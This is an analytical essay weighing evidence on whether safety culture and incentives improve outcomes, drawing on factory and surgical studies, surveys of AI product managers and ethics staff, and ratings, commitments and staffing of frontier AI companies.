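The audit scores are the best evidence in the table. Two outside consultants gave them without knowing which teams had received feedback, and rated only hazards that a team could control itself. The workers' answers are weaker evidence, since people whose supervisor has just begun to ask about their safety may describe everything more favourably.

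Supervisors also talked less about speed, and workers felt less pressure. The trial may have worked partly by reducing the reward for the competing task, a remedy that follows from the multitask model. Zohar and Polachek give no production figures, so the effect on output is unknown.

The trial's second audit took place only six to eight weeks after the feedback ended, and a change of ownership prevented a planned check a year later. Some average scores for teamwork messages are below 1 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least that part of the data contains an error. Zohar and Polachek did not count injuries, and the company was probably too small for even a halving of injuries to be detectable in a few months of records.

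### Team training in operating theatres

The largest study of safety training measured deaths after surgery, which are common enough to count. From 2006, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, trained its surgical teams in communication methods that airline crews use. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical mortality* (Neily, Mills and Young-Xu, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had taken part with 34 that had not yet done so, using a sample of 182,409 operations.

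The death rate fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. But the trained hospitals started with a higher rate, 17 deaths per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups ended at 14. Hospitals tend to improve after a bad year even without help, and the trained hospitals were not chosen at random. Two other results make it more likely that the training caused the improvement. The trained hospitals still did better when Neily and colleagues matched them with similar untrained ones, and deaths fell by 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional three months a hospital spent in the programme.

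Each hospital in the programme spent two months preparing, held a one-day conference, and then had a year of quarterly coaching interviews. Surgical teams had to use a checklist to hold a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. According to *Medical Team Training at VHA reduces rate of adverse events*, the training taught staff to speak up about concerns, and the agency later required such briefings for all invasive procedures. A nurse who has doubts about an operation may find it easier to raise them at a briefing where everybody is expected to speak than by interrupting a surgeon. The study cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the new routine.

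### One checklist, two results

The best-known surgical routine is the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. Before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, the team stops to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the antibiotics and the number of sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied its introduction in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Between the 3,733 patients treated before the change and the 3,955 treated after it, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%.

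The results of individual hospitals are harder to interpret. At a hospital in one poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The antibiotics alone could explain much of that fall. At a hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though the share of patients for whom staff carried out all six steps that the researchers tracked stayed at 94%. Teamwork, which the researchers could not measure, may have improved, or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study.

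Many health systems adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 101 hospitals before and after each one introduced the checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The rate of death in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so deaths in Ontario almost certainly did not fall by 46%, as they had in the eight hospitals, but they may have fallen by less.

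One interpretation is that the checklist works but Ontario used it badly. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and after June 2010 they claimed to use the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarised an editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who was sceptical of such figures. The province also did not require team training. In a Dutch hospital that also made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

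A rough calculation suggests this reading is possible. Suppose full use of the checklist prevents 46% of deaths and anything less does nothing. Ontario's fall in deaths of about 8.5% would then mean that teams used it fully in fewer than one operation in five. If they had matched the Dutch rate of 39%, deaths would have fallen by about 18%, which is still just inside the confidence interval.

The early study may instead have overstated the checklist's benefit. Its eight hospitals knew they were being studied, and seven already had some of the measures in place, so the checklist often only reminded staff of what they normally did. Surgery also tends to become safer over time, which should have made the checklist look better in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues add that thousands of hospitals have introduced the checklist, and that some will have improved by chance and are the ones likely to publish.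 In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If the checklist had no effect, testing 101 hospitals at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about five significant changes.

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) is a medical journal debate between the two sides. In it, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had led the original study, objected that the Ontario analysis covered only three months after the change and included many minor outpatient operations with little risk of death. The second objection is weak, because the inpatient death rate fell by a similar proportion, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

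The better evidence for surgical checklists comes from places that gave hospitals more help. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training. Scotland made the checklist part of a national safety programme, and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% fall in surgical deaths there, with no comparable improvement among patients who had no operation. But the Scottish programme also included other measures. South Carolina's hospitals volunteered, and the state as a whole showed no effect on deaths, so David Urbach and Justin Dimick could reply that the programme had attracted the hospitals most capable of improving.

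The Dutch hospital had the same problem on a smaller scale. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, patients whose teams completed it were far less likely to die, and patients whose teams skipped it were more likely to die. A team with a patient bleeding on the table has less time for a checklist, so teams may have skipped it because their patients were already in danger.

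The only randomised trial that Urbach and Dimick could cite covered two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and its analysis left out patients whose teams had not complied. A moderate benefit from the surgical checklist combined with training is therefore plausible, but a halving of deaths is implausible in a hospital that already does most of what is on the checklist. Nobody has shown that requiring staff to fill in the checklist is enough. According to Haynes and Gawande, when England made it compulsory without much support, hospitals recorded very high rates of use but used it meaningfully only in some places.

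### Whether climate causes injuries or injuries cause climate

Much of the case for safety culture rests on surveys. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled studies of the factors associated with safe work. They found that knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with behaviour, but that the work group's safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. Zohar and Polachek cite this and similar analyses as evidence that safety climate predicts injuries at least as well as any other known indicator, including unguarded machinery.

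One of those analyses, by Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), also found that injuries predict a company's later climate at least as well as its climate predicts later injuries. This seriously weakens the case for reducing injuries by improving climate, because people may think worse of their managers after a colleague has been hurt.

Suppose that 100 factories differ only in their machines. Fifty have old machines and each has a 60% chance of a serious injury in any year. The other fifty have new machines and each has a 20% chance. Safety climate has no effect on injuries, but staff rate it as poor after a year with a serious injury and as good after a year without one.

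| Climate after year 1 | Old machines | New machines | Serious injury in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30 factories | 10 factories | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Good | 20 factories | 40 factories | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Measuring safety climate before injuries occur does not prove that a poor climate causes them. Suppose fifty factories have new machines and fifty have old, more dangerous ones, and workers rate the climate as poor after a serious injury. A researcher who surveyed staff after the first year and counted injuries in the second would find a 50% higher risk of serious injury in factories with a poor climate. But the old machines raised the risk in both years, and the first year's injuries caused the poor climate. Persuading every worker to rate the climate as good would leave the number of factories with a serious injury at 40 a year, while replacing the old machines would cut it to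 20.

Some longitudinal studies guard against this better than others. Zohar (2000), in *A group-level model of safety climate*, measured climate in 53 work groups and found that it predicted minor injuries over the next five months, after allowing for how risky each group's work was. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers' Safety* describes a Danish study led by Ajslev, in which workers who reported more climate problems were more likely to report an accident two years later. A longer gap does not remove the problem, because a dangerous machine may still be there after two years.

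The surest way to test whether safety climate affects outcomes is to change it in randomly chosen groups and measure the results, as Zohar and Polachek did. Their trial is evidence that supervisors' behaviour affects both climate and audit scores. It cannot show whether climate itself affected the scores, because a supervisor who mentions the guard on a saw may also get somebody to repair it.

### Changing routines and changing attitudes

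Organisations often try to change culture directly, although engineers who study accidents warn against treating it as a component that can be installed. Parmelli and colleagues (2011) searched more than 4,000 records for studies of such attempts in health care. They found only two that met their standards, both at high risk of bias, and could not identify any effective strategy that others could copy. This does not mean that culture cannot change, but a hospital buying a culture programme at the time had almost no evidence to guide its choice.

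*Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) reports a field experiment with 520 health-care employees in five organisations. After the programme, participants scored higher on safety climate and behaviour than the comparison group. Among participants, scores were highest for those who noticed better work procedures and whose supervisor backed the programme. Employees who are generally content may rate all of these highly, so this pattern is only weak evidence that procedures mattered.

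*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison, reviewing 100 studies from a literature search up to July 2015. Changes to machines and workplaces prevented more injuries than any other measure, especially when they worked without anyone having to choose to use them. Measures aimed at a group or organisation did better than those aimed at individuals. Efforts to improve safety climate, for example by training leaders to talk about safety, had modest effects over short periods. Training alone did not work, though Dyreborg and colleagues stress that it may still be essential alongside other measures. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality.

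This ranking fits the individual studies fairly well. The supervisors in Zohar's study had authority over their teams' daily work, and their own managers asked them about the results. The veterans' hospitals had to hold briefings and received a year of coaching. Ontario's rule changed what hospitals reported but left much of what happened in the operating theatre up to each team. Researchers have found little benefit from programmes that only told people to care more. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that routine and authority made the difference.

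An AI company could repeat Zohar and Polachek's trial cheaply, since their two coaches were graduate students with about an hour of training. It could ask engineers at random moments whether their manager had last spoken about testing or only about the launch date, and show the answers to half of the managers. Outside auditors who didn't know which managers had seen the answers could then check how many of the planned tests each team had finished. A checklist is less certain to help. The surgical checklist reminds teams of steps that doctors already knew to be useful, such as giving antibiotics on time, and AI developers have few steps with that kind of record.

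The finding about machines counts somewhat against the claim that organisations matter as much as design, because the most effective measures did not depend on people's attitudes. In an AI company, the equivalent of a guard on a saw might be release software that blocks a model's publication until every test result is in, or a filter that engineers cannot switch off for their own use. But people still have to decide to install these measures, and some will have the power to grant exceptions, as NASA's managers did when they waived the rule requiring a backup seal. Zohar and Polachek coached only the lowest level of management, so their trial did not test whether feedback would change the behaviour of people who grant such exceptions.

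## What surveys and interviews in companies using and building AI show

In the factory and hospital studies, auditors, insurers or trained observers could often check what workers did. Research inside companies that use or build AI has mostly lacked such checks. It relies on interviews and questionnaires, which are cheap and reach many companies at once, but staff can report only what they know and are willing to tell.

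### What product managers report

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* looks most directly at leadership and incentives. It concerns product managers, who decide what a product should do and when it is ready to launch. The researchers interviewed 25 of them and surveyed 303 people in product roles about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code).

All 25 interviewees worked in the United States, 20 in the technology industry. A large Californian technology company emailed invitations to its employees and partners, and the researchers then recruited more people through the participants. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such an interview probably care more than most about using AI responsibly.

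Even so, many of them had only a vague idea of what their company expected. One called responsible AI a buzzword. Another had to look up his company's AI principles on Google when the interviewer asked about them. A third said that a product needed so many approvals before launch that he trusted his colleagues to have checked it, which he admitted "may be a cop-out".

People are less likely to act on a problem if they think somebody else is dealing with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In earlier research, engineers and designers had described product managers as the gatekeepers who settle ethical questions, but the product managers saw themselves more as guardrails who keep to standards that others have set. They relied on other teams to raise concerns and often left the decision to their superiors. If every level does this, a concern can pass up the company without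 reaching anyone who feels obliged to act on it.

The survey listed possible difficulties in using generative AI responsibly, and respondents ticked all that they or their team had faced:

| Difficulty | Share of 303 respondents |
|---|---|
| Unclear what "responsibility" looks like | 76.6% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46.2% |
| Lack of training | 39.3% |
| Lack of incentives | 37.0% |
| Lack of support | 17.5% |
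| Unclear expectations, or unclear relevance to their own role | 17.2% |
| None | 27.4% |

The first row counts respondents who did not know what responsible use of AI would look like, not those who did not know whose job it was. Only 17.2% were unclear about what was expected in their own role. The percentages are not fully exact, because 232 people ticked the first row and 83 ticked "none", so at least 12 of the 303 must have ticked both.

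Lack of incentives comes fourth, behind unclear meaning, missing resources and missing training. This counts a little against putting incentives at the centre of the argument, but respondents who ticked "lack of incentives" were probably thinking of a missing reward for careful work, and a launch date is an incentive too. When respondents rated several difficulties on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), business pressure got the highest average, 3.65.

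Fear of speaking up was milder. Discomfort about raising issues averaged 2.92 and worry about being seen as a troublemaker averaged 2.59, both slightly below the middle of the scale. People who were unclear about expectations felt more discomfort than the others (3.23 against 2.85) and worried more about being seen as troublemakers (2.87 against 2.54), though the second gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Telling staff what to look out for may therefore help them to object, although people who are already uneasy may also be quicker to call their instructions unclear.

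Supervisors who encouraged respondents to think about responsibility seem to have got more suggestions from them (a correlation of 0.46) but not to have made them more comfortable raising problems (−0.02). One explanation is that a supervisor can welcome a suggested improvement without delaying the schedule, but may have to delay it to accept an objection to a launch. In Zohar and Polachek's study, by contrast, supervisors also talked less about speed.

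### Cheap practices and expensive ones

The researchers then compared eight responsible practices with four conditions in the respondent's organisation: formal policies, general principles, commitment from leaders, and incentives. While 42.6% of respondents had taken training in ethical or responsible AI, only 14.2% had done adversarial testing (red-teaming).

People who reported policies, principles or committed leaders were more likely to report each of the eight practices. Incentives had no such link with considering data privacy or with building or using ways to make a system more transparent. Both take few resources. For example, a product manager can read an AI model's terms of service alone in an afternoon, without anyone's approval. The links with incentives were strongest for practices that need money, time and other teams, such as audits, tests for bias and adversarial testing.

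Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts roughly this pattern. Reading the terms of service takes hardly any effort away from shipping the product, so a manager who cares about safety will do it even if her bonus doesn't reward it. Three weeks of adversarial testing takes much more effort away from the launch, so her concern alone is less likely to be enough.

Company size could also explain why incentives and expensive practices occur together, even if neither affects the other. A large company is more likely than a small one to have formal performance targets, an audit team and specialists who attack its products to find weaknesses.

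The researchers see some hope in the low-effort practices, which they call a form of "recoupling", in which individual managers narrow the gap between principles and daily work without waiting for the organisation. They also observe that these practices tended not to slow product development, and that bolder steps, such as stopping a product from shipping, remained rare. That is a reason to expect less from the low-effort practices. In the tax assistant example, a conscientious product manager could have checked the privacy terms and published a clear description of the product, and customers would still have paid penalties, because only a delay could have helped them.

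### "Fourteen times more likely"

The study's best-known result is that leadership commitment and organisational principles make some responsible practices "up to fourteen times more likely". The figure comes from an odds ratio of 14.44 between having formal policies and doing adversarial testing. When a practice is fairly common, an odds ratio this high is much larger than the ratio of probabilities.

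The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 5% of people in organisations without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. An odds ratio of 14.44 means that the odds in organisations with a policy are 14.44 times as high, which is 0.76. To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus the odds, so 0.76/1.76 gives 43%. In general, if *p* is the share without the condition and *R* is the odds ratio, the share with the condition is

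Rp / (1 − p + Rp)

Going from 5% to 43% is an increase of about 8.6 times. The more common a practice already is, the more the odds ratio overstates the change:

| Practice and condition | Odds ratio | Assumed share without the condition | Resulting share with it | Real increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing, with formal policies | 14.44 | 5% | 43% | 8.6 times |
| Responsible AI training, with principles | 7.06 | 21% | 65% | 3.1 times |

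I chose starting shares that fit the survey's totals.

The first row would give the overall 14.2% if about a quarter of respondents had a formal policy, and the second would give roughly 42.6% if about half had principles.

An increase of 8.6 times would still be large, but the true figure is probably smaller. This estimate is the largest of 32, covering eight practices under four conditions, and the largest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high because chance helped to put it at the top. It is also very uncertain, since 14.2% of 303 is only 43 people. If a quarter of respondents had a policy, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 7 to about 31.

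### One person reporting both cause and effect

The word "make" in the claim is a bigger problem than the number, because the same respondent reported both whether her organisation had a policy and whether she followed the practice. Respondents can be wrong about whether a policy exists. The man who looked up his company's principles on Google might well have answered in a survey that it had none, although it did.

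Suppose 300 people work for companies that have the same policy and do the same amount of testing, but only half of the people are well informed about their company.

| | Report a policy | Of these, report testing | Report no policy | Of these, report testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed (150) | 120 | 36 | 30 | 9 |
| Poorly informed (150) | 30 | 1 | 120 | 4 |
| Total (300) | 150 | 37 | 150 | 13 |

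Among people who report a policy, 37 of 150 also report testing, compared with 13 of the other 150. The odds ratio is about 3.5, even though the policy had no effect. Ignorance on this scale would not produce an odds ratio of 14, so it probably does not explain the whole result. Company size, a manager's interest in the subject and the wish to give consistent answers could each contribute to the result.

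The sample also limits what the figures mean for AI developers. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only about half described themselves as product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. One in five worked in information technology, while others came from manufacturing, retail, finance and health care. Few can have worked at the handful of companies that build the most capable models. A marketing specialist at a retailer has no reason to test an AI model by attacking it, so the 14.2% is weak evidence of how many companies test their systems.

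The survey measured practices, some of which have a poor record elsewhere. Training, which 42.6% had taken, did not prevent injuries by itself in the workplace studies that Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed. Adversarial testing is more promising because it can reveal a specific fault, but someone must then fix it before launch, and the survey did not follow any product to see whether that happened.

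### Staff whose job is to raise problems

Rakova and colleagues interviewed people who work full-time on AI ethics and found that the problems they faced most often were a lack of accountability, poorly informed decisions about performance trade-offs, and misaligned incentives. Decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. Similarly, employers improved after OSHA's press releases because they feared a response from their workers.

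Another research team interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, or had done so within the previous three years. The team asked separately which new practices the staff were trying to introduce (the third link in the chain from commitment to outcome) and whether they managed to change any product (part of the way to the fourth). The ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their work was hard to quantify, while their colleagues had numerical targets. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, and people who raised problems took a personal risk.

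The second difficulty is the multitask problem again, because nobody can count the harm that an ethics specialist prevented.

Personal circumstances also affect how freely employees can object. Widder and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers with ethical concerns about their work, and found that money worries, immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives limited what they could do. This qualifies the idea that scarce AI researchers can discipline a company by threatening to leave. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer has much less of that power than an equally skilled colleague whose visa does not.

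The interview studies agree with one another, and with the product managers, that launches usually take priority over safety concerns. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the studies all rely on people who were interested enough in the subject to talk about it. Someone whose objection led to a quick fix may not have thought it worth telling a researcher about. Interviews are therefore good evidence of how incentives get in the way of a warning, but they can't reliably show how often this happens.

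### How many people stay silent

Surveys should be better at measuring how often staff keep quiet, and several recent ones have produced alarming figures. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports research by Writer, a company that sells an AI platform to businesses. Of the employees surveyed, 28% had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation.

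These two figures do not show how many people saw a harmful output and kept it to themselves. The two groups may overlap almost completely or not at all, so that share could be anywhere from zero to 28%. An employee who has never seen a harmful output can still feel unsafe about reporting one, and her answer is then evidence about safety climate.

Who was surveyed also matters. Angelo (2026) describes a survey by Writer and Workplace Intelligence in which half of the 2,400 respondents were executives, who risk much less than junior staff when they report a problem. Vendors also have an interest in the results. Writer's head, May Habib, commented that the leaders who redesign their operations around cooperation between people and AI agents are the ones pulling ahead, which gives companies a reason to buy Writer's products.

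Employees of companies that only use AI cannot tell us much about the companies that build it. A survey from October 2026 seemed to fill this gap. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity, the company shares that many employees receive in instalments while they stay.

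Movchan Agency sponsored this survey. In July, *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) had reported that a public relations firm of that name was pitching stories to journalists through publicists who did not exist, some with AI-generated faces. The survey's numbers may still be accurate, but a firm that earns its living by getting stories into the press gains from a startling percentage, and such a percentage is of little use unless readers know how many people answered and how the firm found them.

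Another problem is that the headline mentions only safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns together. An engineer who doubted a sales figure in a slide and said nothing would therefore count.

Even if the 82% is accurate, it is less damning than it sounds, because the question was whether this had ever happened. Suppose that everyone holds back a concern in one meeting out of a hundred, at random. After 171 meetings, which many employees attend in a year, the chance of having done so at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁷¹, or 82%, and the chance of having done so more than once is 51%, close to the 54% in the survey. The survey's figures could therefore come from an industry in which people speak up 99 times out of 100, or from one in which most people are always afraid and a few never are. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask about a fixed period,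 such as the last month, and about one kind of concern.

AIWI, a nonprofit that works for better legal protection of employees in AI, has set up a survey with more safeguards. It is anonymous, does not record IP addresses and makes every question optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. The ethics board of Coventry University approved it. These safeguards should encourage frightened people to answer honestly. However, nobody can easily confirm that respondents work where they say they do, and answers that do not name an employer cannot be used to compare companies.

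Anonymous surveys can also be badly misleading because of who chooses to answer. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 staff, or 10%, are afraid to report a safety problem. If 40% of the frightened staff answer a survey on the subject because they have something to say, and only 5% of the others answer, 40 of the 85 respondents are afraid, or 47%. If the frightened staff are wary of surveys too, and 5% of them answer compared with 20% of the others, 5 of the 185 respondents are afraid, or 3%.

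Collecting more answers narrows this range. If 900 of the 1,000 staff answer, the measured share cannot exceed 11%, even if every frightened person is among them. A volunteer survey is unlikely to get that many replies, but a regulator or auditor could ask for that response rate and have an outside body collect the replies, so that managers never see who wrote what. Asking the same question every six months would also show whether fear falls after a company changes its bonuses or protects people who report problems.

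## What AI companies' published commitments, ratings and staffing show

Surveys depend on who answers them, so researchers have also studied public information about AI companies. They have compared developers' safety frameworks, checked old promises against public records and counted staff on LinkedIn. This evidence covers the few companies that build the most capable models, which the surveys mostly miss, and other people can check it. But the companies decide what to publish. A safety framework sets out what leaders promise, which is the first step from commitment to outcome, and sometimes names the people with authority to act on it. It does not show whether the promises were kept, such as whether testers got the time they were promised.

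### How researchers scored risk culture

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frontier AI safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assesses the twelve frameworks that had appeared. The researchers drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each. Anthropic came first with 34% overall, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on every subject from its competitors would have scored 54%.

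Three criteria concern culture: the tone that leaders set, what the company does to make staff aware of risk in their work (called "risk culture"), and whether employees can safely report a breach. On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These examples earned or lost points:

| Company | Criterion | What the company wrote | Score |
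|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Risk culture | Risk-aware practices in engineers' and product managers' daily work, interviews with engineering teams, regular safety drills | 75% |
| Anthropic | Risk culture | Compulsory periodic training in information security | 50% |
| xAI | Risk culture | A possible survey of employees' views on future developments | 50% |
| Meta | Tone | A wish to advance AI and release it responsibly, with no detail on the risks | 10% |
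| Google DeepMind | Tone | A note that the framework complements Google's existing safety practices | 10% |
| Anthropic | Speaking up | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, no contracts that stop staff raising safety concerns | 90% |
| OpenAI | Speaking up | A whistleblowing policy, but no promise not to retaliate | 25% |

The researchers scored companies on whether they had described a practice, and warn that they could not judge whether it works. NVIDIA's drills, for example, may be excellent or may never have taken place. xAI earned half marks for saying that it might hold a survey, and averaged 58% for culture, second only to Anthropic's 63%. Yet xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that scored 90% for speaking up.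 The researchers disclose this, but it is still a conflict of interest.

Culture has little effect on the overall ranking because it makes up only a tenth of one of four equally weighted parts, or 2.5% of the total. This weight is sensible because culture is so hard to judge from a text.

The findings on authority are more useful, because a document can at least name the person who may stop a release. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead. But the median score for having a senior risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in any detail. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence on dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, much as Thiokol's managers could overrule their engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

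The researchers estimate that a typical company could substantially improve safety by matching the best existing frameworks, provided that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. Nobody has tested whether they are.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red-teaming and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these down into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

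The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, so this promise matters for safety as well as for business. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company described its security for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three conditions.

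The 17% figure measures disclosure and may not reflect how secure the companies are. They had not promised to publish their defences, and detailed descriptions could help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. Elsewhere, commitments that didn't apply to a company raised its score. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, many of them because their models produce neither.

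The question most relevant to the argument about organisations was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Wang and colleagues gave the point only to Google and Inflection, which had made the team's assessments part of preparing a model for launch. OpenAI had the best overall score but did not get this point. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, because an attacker would gain little from learning which team can delay a launch.

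Some promises were too vague to score reliably. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Two researchers scored every question separately, disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers, and settled the disagreements by discussion.

The study also cannot show whether signing changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Lee and colleagues could use years of earlier infection counts to test the effect of Medicare's rule, but no such record exists of what AI companies did before they signed.

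### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings until 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents, research papers, test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each heading should count, and the institute averaged the grades.

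In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. In governance and accountability, which covers company structure and whistleblower protection, Anthropic received a B and four companies an F. No company scored above a D+ on plans for controlling AI systems that might threaten humanity.

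Because the reviewers looked beyond written policies, they could sometimes notice gaps between a company's policy and its practice. They judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

The index has attracted several objections. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that the seven reviewers agreed or that they disagreed widely. Two of the ten headings under information sharing credit companies for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

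Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, even though their customers can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about a customer-service chatbot, whose owner knows what it must not do, but it is much weaker for someone who downloads a model to misuse it, since that person will not add controls.

For the companies that all or most of the raters covered, the rankings are broadly similar:

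| Company | Framework, overall | Framework, culture | White House commitments | Safety index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 63% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 20% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 3% | 67% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 77% (Google) | C |
| xAI | 16% | 58% | Did not sign | F |

This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the raters read many of the same documents and a company that publishes more scores better with all of them. The scores in the culture column hardly match those in the others. xAI ranked second of the twelve companies for written culture, but the index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. This is only one company, but it is a reason not to treat the culture score as a measure of actual culture.

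Comparing the ratings with harm would be difficult even if somebody could count the harm. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and only 5 of those (about 4%) match the ratings exactly or with one pair of neighbours swapped. A looser match could plausibly arise by chance. The company with the most users would also tend to have the most incidents, however careful it was.

### Counting safety staff

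Staffing is harder to exaggerate than a policy, because employees cost money. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading AI companies how many of their employees work on safety, and they declined to tell her. For her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), she turned instead to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

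The estimate could be too high or too low. According to the full column, which Mint reprinted, Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws). It also missed staff whose online profiles do not mention safety. If it found only one in three safety staff, the true share would be about 10%. Nobody knows what share would be enough.

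OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figure was too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that the count of 119 people attributed to it materially understated the number whose day job is reducing risk. This is plausible, since an engineer who builds a filter into a chatbot may prevent more harm than a researcher in a separate safety department.

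But if safety staff work in product teams, their pay and promotion may depend on the people who want to launch. This gives up the separation of tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested. A company that spreads safety work across its teams needs another way to protect it, such as having a separate manager set those employees' pay. Headcount does not show whether such protection exists, and 50 testers who can block a release may make a company safer than 500 who cannot.

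Computing power might be a better measure, since AI research needs it and a company can record how much each team uses. According to Olson, OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote 20% of its computing power to safety research under a new team, but it dissolved the team within a year.

### What happened to the promise to pause

A commitment is most informative when keeping it would be expensive. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frontier safety frameworks. It required stricter protection against misuse and theft for models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place in time.

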